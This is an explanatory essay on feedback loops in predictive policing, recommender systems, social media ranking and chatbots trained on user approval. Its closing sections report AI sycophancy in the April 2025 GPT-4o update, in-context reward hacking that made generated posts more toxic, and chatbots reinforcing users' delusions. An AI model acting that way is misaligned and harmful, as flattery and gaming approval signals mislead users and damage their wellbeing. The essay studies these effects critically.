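The odds that a new record comes from B are always 1.1 times the odds that an old one does. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols therefore approaches 100%, even though B has only 52.4% of the crime.

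The proof concerns the very long run, and a difference this small takes a very long time to have a large effect. On the average path, B reaches two-thirds of the patrols only once A's records have grown about a thousandfold, which takes roughly 800 years if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour.

A wider gap speeds this up. Forgetting does too, because new finds then carry more weight. Ensign and colleagues included both when they ran the urn on the two Oakland areas, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and a 1% chance each day that any given ball would disappear. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the busier area, which had 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug use. Forgetting can also end patrols in a district permanently, because once its last ball is gone, no patrol returns to find another crime there.

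### How residents' reports and a correction change the result

Many police records begin with a call from a resident, which can come in without a patrol nearby. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the urn, so a district gains balls even on days without a visit. By their formula, if reports and patrol finds have equal weight and the districts have equal crime, only a third of a lead in patrols carries over into the new records, a gain of 0.33 instead of 1. With the same weights and crime rates of 10% and 11%, B settles at 53.6% of the patrols, about one percentage point too high. With nine-tenths of the weight on patrol finds, it settles at 62%.

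Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports can't remove the error completely, but at equal weights the remaining error is small. For the two Oakland areas, the formula gives 59.9% instead of 56.7%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police, and more data of the same kind would not fix that.

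Ensign and colleagues propose a correction to how patrol finds enter the records. After each find, the algorithm draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball is the other colour. If A gets 90 of 100 visits and B gets 10, and one visit in ten turns up a crime in either district, the officer makes nine finds in A and one in B. A find in A has a 10% chance of entering the records and a find in B has a 90% chance, so on average each district gains 0.9 of a record despite the unequal patrols.

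The table shows how much of the new data goes to B for different shares of patrols, again with rates of 10% and 11%.

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new records: finds only | Finds and reports, equal weight | Finds only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 65.5% | 52.4% |

In the example above, the correction discards more than four-fifths of the finds. A police force could instead keep every find and divide its weight by the chance that a patrol was there, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. Both methods require a record of where patrols went, including visits on which they found nothing, and neither can estimate crime in a district that patrols never visit.

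Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, retraining it each simulated day on the previous 180 days of Oakland data. Across 300 one-year runs, the predicted shares varied wildly without the correction, but with it they fluctuated noisily around the right values. The test assumed that an officer finds crime at its true rate on every visit. If officers search more people in one district than in another, they will find more crime per visit there, and the corrected algorithm will treat this as a real difference in crime rates.

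### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines a more general question than the urn model does, namely when repeated retraining converges if a model's predictions influence its data. It defines a model as stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use produces the same model.

Their condition uses three numbers. The first, ε, is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by a certain distance, the data that result from using them differ by at most ε times that distance. The other two describe the loss function, the formula that scores how badly predictions miss and that training tries to minimise. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, so a large γ holds the trained model firmly in place. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model's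 parameters change, so a large β allows a small shift in the data to pull the model further. Then

distance from the stable model after retraining ≤ (ε · β / γ) × distance before

The factor in brackets is an upper limit on the gain. If ε is below γ/β, the gain is below 1 and retraining converges on a single stable model, though perhaps slowly if the gain is near 1. If ε is at or above γ/β, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never converges, but a particular system may still converge.

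The model can fail by swinging back and forth between forecasts. Suppose a forecast of crime brings enough patrols to prevent all of it, while a forecast of no crime brings none. After a forecast of crime, the model is retrained on a quiet period and predicts no crime. The patrols leave, crime returns, and the next retraining switches the forecast back.

A stable model can also mislead. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance of heads. Retraining moves the forecast to 60%, then 63%, then 63.9%, and it settles at about 64.3%. The forecast then exactly matches the rate of heads, so an accuracy check would find nothing wrong, even though 4.3 points of that rate come from the model's influence. The problem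 is worse for a police force, because the accuracy check would use records that miss crimes nobody saw.

Later work has loosened the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the requirement that the loss be convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks don't meet. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining reaches stability however the data respond to the model, if the operator picks at random among the models trained so far instead of always using the newest. Under either result, the stable model can still give an incorrect picture of crime.

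### What the Los Angeles trial measured

The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported its effects on crime, and *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. Every day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm of the kind Lum and Isaac tested picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. The officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked them. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

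The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but arrests inside the boxes were much higher on days when the algorithm was used.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's days | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's days |
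|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The North Hollywood figures for the algorithm's days are adjusted because there were fewer of them.) The algorithm's boxes had two to three times as many reported crimes as the analyst's, so Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts. The figures fit that explanation. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders did this research themselves, which is a reason to repeat the study independently but not to dismiss its randomisation.

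The trial is weak evidence about the loop, for two reasons. The algorithm learned from crimes that people had reported, so the extra arrests did not become training data. The source of the map also changed from day to day within each division, so the trial measured only how algorithmic patrols affected arrests on the same day. Any feedback that built up in the crime records over months could have affected patrols on both kinds of day, and comparing them would have missed it. Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not count stops and searches without an arrest, and that their comparison can't show whether police arrest some groups too often under both methods.

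When the model's input is reported crime, the loop may even run in the opposite direction. If patrols deter burglars, fewer victims call, the predicted rate falls and the patrols move on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls such loops self-negating, in contrast to self-fulfilling ones. The Los Angeles results lean in this direction. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analyst's, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

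So the simulations and the trial are compatible. The same software could produce a balancing loop for burglary and a reinforcing one for drug possession, which police mostly discover through their own patrols. Brantingham and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs change to arrests or to offences that police pursue at their own discretion.

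### Audits of products in use

Independent checks are rare because vendors have not released their raw data (The Markup, 2021). The Markup's audit used actual PredPol predictions, which Lum and Isaac did not have. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the audit found the number of predictions was often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. This is strong evidence of unequal attention, but it can't distinguish a feedback loop from an initial difference in reported crime. To tell them apart, a police force would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they find.

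In 2023 the journalists Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes people later reported, and fewer than 100 matched. Each prediction covered a small area during a single shift, so most were bound to miss, and a fairer test would compare them with an analyst's choices, as the Los Angeles trial did. Still, a hit rate below half a percent gives officers little reason to follow the predictions.

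None of these findings clearly stopped the product. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020, citing their budget. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Police forces are still adopting forecasting tools, now often as part of larger AI programmes. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing* lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police among deployed systems. It warns that offences police discover through stop and search are especially likely to create a feedback loop. RUSI's *Police.AI*, a February 2026 commentary from a British defence and security think tank, includes predictive analytics among the tools a new national centre could spread. The government launched that centre in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, an article from the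 Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. The article also reports that University of South Florida researchers began a pilot with Sarasota police in February 2026 to forecast crime patterns and help place patrols in real time.

Most new evidence about the loop still comes from simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and found that patrols were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. This agrees with the urn model, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a real department, where commanders override maps and residents keep calling the police.

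The inputs are also changing. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of those stops influence later selections, there will be almost no independent reports to correct the loop, because people rarely report what is in a stranger's car.

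## Recommendation systems: ranking by past clicks

A recommendation system learns little about items it doesn't show, because people can click only on what they see. They also click most on the items at the top. A system that ranks items by past clicks therefore helps create the data it learns from. When an item gets more exposure, it gets more clicks, which raise its score and give it still more exposure.

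Suppose a web page ranks two equally appealing videos, A and B, by total clicks. The video in first place gets 100 clicks a day and the one in second place gets 57. This ratio comes from a formula that *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses to approximate how clicks fall with rank. If A starts with 11 clicks and B with 10, that one extra click keeps A in first place permanently. After ten days, A has 1,011 clicks and B has 580. The lead grows by the same 43 clicks every day because the number of daily visitors is fixed, so a straight-line forecast would work here.

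Suppose that B is 50% more appealing than A. In second place it gets 86 clicks a day, still fewer than A's 100, so it never reaches the top, where it would get 150. B could overtake A only if it were at least 74% more appealing. The platform can avoid this mistake by dividing each video's clicks by the share that its position normally attracts, much like the weighting of patrol finds in policing. To do this, it must record each video's position on the page.

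In this example people's tastes stay fixed, and only the platform's estimate of them is wrong. The loop can also change people's tastes, if seeing more of something makes them want more of it, and the supply of content, if people publish more of whatever ranks well.

### More alike, but no better served

Chaney and colleagues simulated a community of 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items in every interval. Each user picked one item at a time, weighing its rank against their own estimate of its value. In one version, the platform trained its recommender once, after 50 intervals, then used it for another 50. In the other, it started using the recommender after ten intervals and retrained it on all the accumulated data in each of the remaining 90.

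The study paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both picked divided by the number at least one of them picked. If each picked ten items and five were the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the study compared each pair's overlap with the same pair's overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

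When the system was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With constant retraining, the overlap kept rising whether the system ranked by popularity, content, friends' choices or statistical patterns in who picked what, but not when the order was random. Users' picks became more alike without a matching gain in value, and the users whose picks fell furthest short of the ideal value had generally become most like their nearest neighbour.

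A platform could easily miss this because developers often test a new recommender by checking how well it predicts past clicks. Chaney and colleagues point out that this test favours methods similar to the one that produced the clicks. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data to account for earlier recommendations made users' behaviour less alike and increased the value they got.

### When interest feeds on itself

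Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simplest model, a user's interest in an item after each showing is

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) · μₜ + b

where μₜ is the interest before the showing, positive for liking and negative for dislike. The constant b is a steady drift, and k sets how strongly interest feeds on itself, so 1 + k is the gain. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k at −0.1 and b at 0.2, for example, it settles at 2 however often the platform shows the item. If k is above 0, interest moves away from that point exponentially, and at k = 0.05 the distance doubles about every 14 showings.

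People don't respond so regularly, so Jiang and colleagues also studied a version of the model that includes chance. They prove that interest runs off to one extreme or the other if the platform keeps showing the item, no single change in interest exceeds some fixed size, and the average change pushes interest further out by at least some minimum amount once it is far enough from zero. They also prove, under much milder conditions, that interest will at some point pass any given level. This weaker result is not evidence of reinforcement, because a walk that goes up or down at the toss of a fair coin also meets those conditions.

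If a user's interests behave this way, the recommender controls only how fast the narrowing happens. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every method except random order soon narrowed to five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly narrowed faster than two that had to learn them by trial and error.

Random exploration means sometimes showing items regardless of their score. Adding a little of it to the all-knowing recommender sped up the narrowing, because chance exposure uncovered items whose appeal could grow faster. Adding more slowed the narrowing down. With a fixed catalogue, even a purely random order only delays the drift, since the same items keep coming back. To prevent the drift, a platform must limit how often anyone sees a given item, which requires a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time. Jiang and colleagues did not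 estimate k for real people, and they note that nobody can observe interest directly. Experiments are needed to find out whether the gain is above 1.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Both models leave out the people who make the content, whose reactions became a serious problem after Facebook changed its News Feed in January 2018. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal company documents to report on the change for The Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the feed would favour exchanges with friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was worse for well-being. The documents show that the company also had a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually leave.

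Facebook measured success in points: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. The reported points don't distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones. Another component raised a post in the feed, and so helped it spread, if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

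The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly rose. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users had already said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was getting the most engagement. His example was a BuzzFeed post about white people that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

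Facebook's researchers then heard the same from politicians. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India had similar complaints. Company data scientists concluded that the algorithm's heavy weighting of reshares was giving angry voices more reach.

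This testimony is unusually direct evidence that a ranking rule changed what people published, but it doesn't show by how much. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and BuzzFeed had a reason to object because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, with the clashes over Catalan independence.

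A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that a team worked on limiting the damage. In spring 2020 Facebook gave less weight to predicted resharing for civic and health content, after tests showed that this curbed false posts. Zuckerberg declined to extend the change widely if it materially lowered the interaction score, so the fix was judged by the same measure that had caused the problem. In August 2021, three years after the first surveys, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

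### The algorithm or the user?

People who click on recommended posts that are angry or extreme may simply like such posts, and counting the clicks can't show whether they would have found them without the recommender. According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), click counts attribute roughly 10–30% of a site's activity to recommenders, which is probably an overestimate. Someone shopping for winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

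Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made the missing comparison between what people chose to watch and what they would have seen by following recommendations. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 YouTube users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random sidebar video, and the third took a random homepage video. With repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 viewing histories.

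On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for viewers of centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003 points on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. The difference hardly changed over the following 60 videos, so there was no sign of a loop that pulls viewers further with every click. When other bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though some remained on the homepage.

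These results count strongly against the idea that YouTube's recommendations alone were leading viewers to extremes in the early 2020s. They don't cover the period before 2019, when YouTube changed its system and claimed that people were watching much less borderline content. The study also covered only desktop viewing and compressed months of activity into two or three days. More importantly, bots don't change their minds, so they can be used to test how YouTube responds to a viewer's history but not how months of recommendations affect the viewer. The real person's history also already included any recommendations they had accepted, so it doesn't reflect only their own taste.

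### Experiments on real feeds

Trials with people can test that other half of the loop. During the 2020 US election, academics ran several with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced consenting users' algorithmic feeds with reverse-chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

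A second trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, involved 23,377 users and reduced the content that the treated group saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Such sources supply at least three-quarters of what 20.6% of adult US users see, according to Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023). The reduction did not make attitudes less polarised or extreme, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). The review also reports that reducing reshared posts, which Facebook's own researchers had blamed, had no effect on polarised opinions.

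These were large randomised trials, and all of them weakened or removed something people had already lived with for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the trial, 1,206 of these users had been using the chronological feed, so roughly half of that group had the algorithm switched on. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

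| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 is modest but noticeable. About 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

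The followed accounts help explain why turning off the algorithm had so little effect. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some people followed them, so those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. The follows that the algorithm prompted also became input to its later rankings, and they remain after it is turned off.

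The comparison is limited because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and most participants only self-reported whether they had kept to their assigned feed. The shift might also come more from a constant tilt in the ranking than from feedback, since X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts even in Democrats' feeds, from 5.4% to 9.3%.

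Other researchers have tested the effect of changing the order of posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to move hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing more of these posts increased people's dislike of the other party (affective polarisation), and seeing fewer reduced it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own among 9,386 users and reports lower polarisation without a loss of engagement. These trials show that the order of posts can affect feelings, but not that a platform's ranking amplifies its own effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer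 to testing that. In a controlled experiment, personalised rankings that also rewarded engagement increased audience polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

### A steady push or a growing one

For individual users, the loop looks real but weak over weeks or months. The loop through publishers could be stronger, but feed experiments are poorly suited to detecting it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that these experiments violate the standard assumption that one person's result doesn't depend on which treatment others receive. When a few thousand people leave the algorithmic feed, publishers keep writing for everyone who is still on it, and the few thousand see those posts too. The 2020 trials and Facebook's internal memos may therefore both be right.

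Researchers need to compare people with similar histories and randomly assigned rankings to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own preferences. They also need to measure the difference at least twice while the treatment continues to find out whether a loop amplifies it. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X was measured in a single survey after about seven weeks, and very different processes could have produced it. If the algorithm pushes opinion by 0.06 standard deviations each week and half of any accumulated shift fades by the next, the total is 0.12 after seven weeks and still 0.12 after fourteen. If it pushes by 0.017 a week and nothing fades, the total is 0.12 after seven weeks and 0.24 after fourteen. If it pushes by only 0.0093 a week but the accumulated shift grows by 20% a week, the total is 0.12 after seven weeks and 0.55 after fourteen.

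To measure the feedback loop that runs through publishers, a platform would need to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities, chosen at random, and track what people there post. Platforms can do this. Hagey and Horwitz report that by April 2020 Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

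## Chatbots that learn from users' approval

Facebook ranked posts on the assumption that a comment or a reshare meant a post was worth showing. Chatbot developers make a similar assumption when they treat a user's thumbs-up as a sign that an answer was good. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear.

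Approval can feed back through two loops. In training, users' ratings of one version become part of the reward used to train the next. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year after adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024, so a round of this loop took about ten weeks. Within a conversation, the chatbot agrees with an idea, and the user becomes more confident in it and states it more firmly, which draws more agreement. This second loop doesn't change the model, and a round can take less than a minute.

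### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI refines a chatbot by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting it to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, and others reward answers that users like. For the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they probably weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

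OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

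Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, had raised little concern. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It decided to trust the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions.

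The A/B test was a poor check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If ratings favour agreement, training on them produces a more agreeable model, and that model will do well on a test that counts ratings. Facebook had the same problem when it used the interaction score to judge changes to its ranking.

The episode is good evidence that training on users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic, which is one step in the feedback loop. It is weaker evidence that the effect compounds, because OpenAI withdrew the model before its users' ratings could do much to shape a successor. OpenAI also published no figures for how much more the model agreed with users, or how much of the increase came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

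OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant rating, but someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied with it for months.

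A model can also drift towards approval without retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which a language model wrote posts for Twitter and revised them over several rounds, using feedback on which versions were more engaging. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxic posts, but the feedback didn't penalize them. The audience was simulated, so the experiment can't show how quickly this would happen with real followers. Pan and colleagues recommended testing models over more rounds of feedback, since a test that stops early can miss a side effect that is still growing.

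### A small bias that grew in the laboratory

A chatbot's errors can return to it through its users only if the users adopt some of them. Glickman and Sharot ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether people do this (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65.3% of 300 new groups as more sad. The bias had grown from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

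The network had no such bias when the researchers trained it on correct labels. It enlarged the bias in the human answers because those answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When pictures only weakly predict their labels, a network can improve its score by choosing the more common label more often. To confirm this, the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. When they switched 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", the network did not enlarge the bias, which stayed at 3 points.

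Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. In the last 50 trials with the network, they called 61.4% sad in their first answers, before they saw the network's answer for that trial.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the original participants' answers. These people called 54.8% of the groups sad, not significantly different from the original 53.1%. In two other versions, the researchers told participants that the network was a person, or that the people were an AI.

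| Source of the other answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first 50 trials | "More sad" in last 50 trials | Changed answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | 51.5% on average | no significant trend | 11.3% |

People deferred far more often when they thought they were dealing with an AI, so their trust in the technology helps strengthen the loop. Over one full pass, a bias of 3 points in some people became an average bias of 6 points in others, and 11 by the end, so the loop multiplied the bias by about 2 or more. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the last group's answers, so nobody knows whether another pass would have increased the bias again. Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, either.

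Their second experiment showed that the same process can also make people more accurate. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots moved from left to right, alongside algorithms whose estimates were accurate, noisy or about 25 points too high. With the biased algorithm, people's estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a longer follow-up it fell by 3.6 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. Asking users whether a chatbot has swayed them would therefore be an unreliable check.

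The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers requested portraits of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants had to pick which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, judging by their faces. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated portraits and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

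### How a careful reasoner could spiral

None of these systems adjusted its answers to please the person using it. A sycophantic chatbot does. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what can happen to a user who draws perfectly logical conclusions from what she reads. She starts out undecided about a claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous, which is in fact false. Each round has four steps:

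1. She states an opinion. The surer she is of the false claim, the likelier she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her stated opinion and makes it up if necessary.
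4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply that confirms the false claim multiplies the simulated user's odds on it by 1.5, and each reply that contradicts it divides them by 1.5. One confirmation raises her belief from 50% to 60%, so she is more likely to state the claim next time. A second raises it to 69% and a third to 77%. Once confirmations outnumber contradictions by 12, she is over 99% sure, which meets the study's threshold for a catastrophic spiral. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users reached that threshold. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

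Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true evidence, which made spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them. In their model, if the user states the false claim, a fully sycophantic chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she states the truth, the chatbot misleads her only when both pieces point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). When she is 50% sure of the false claim, the chance of a misleading reply averages 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure, misleading replies become more likely than accurate ones, and her belief tends to keep rising. There is about a 9% chance that the first three replies are all misleading, which is enough to take her past that point.

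Warning the user also helped, but only partly. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, a user who suspected sycophancy and tried to estimate its extent still spiralled more often than one talking to an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to spot and spirals were less common.

The study treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but this is true only within the model, where the chatbot is her only source of evidence. A real person can ask a friend or a doctor, whose opinion can act as a balancing loop. The danger is greater for people who lose those contacts. Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case the study describes, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice.

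### What real chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model sorted the 391,562 messages using 28 descriptions of behaviour, and labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The language model's labels matched those of most human raters in 78% of 560 checks, so these percentages are approximate.

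*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses what appear to be logs from the same 19 people to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the chance that later messages from both the user and the chatbot will be delusional, and this effect fades with each turn.

| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until half is gone | Average accumulated influence |
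|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

(The strengths are on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.) A version without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs significantly worse. The users' messages had a strong effect that faded quickly, while the chatbots' earlier messages did most to keep a delusion going. Sycophancy, in the ordinary sense of agreeing with the user, was therefore only part of the problem.

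If this is right, starting a new conversation should help, because it doesn't include the model's earlier replies. But users can undo the reset. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study had a chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

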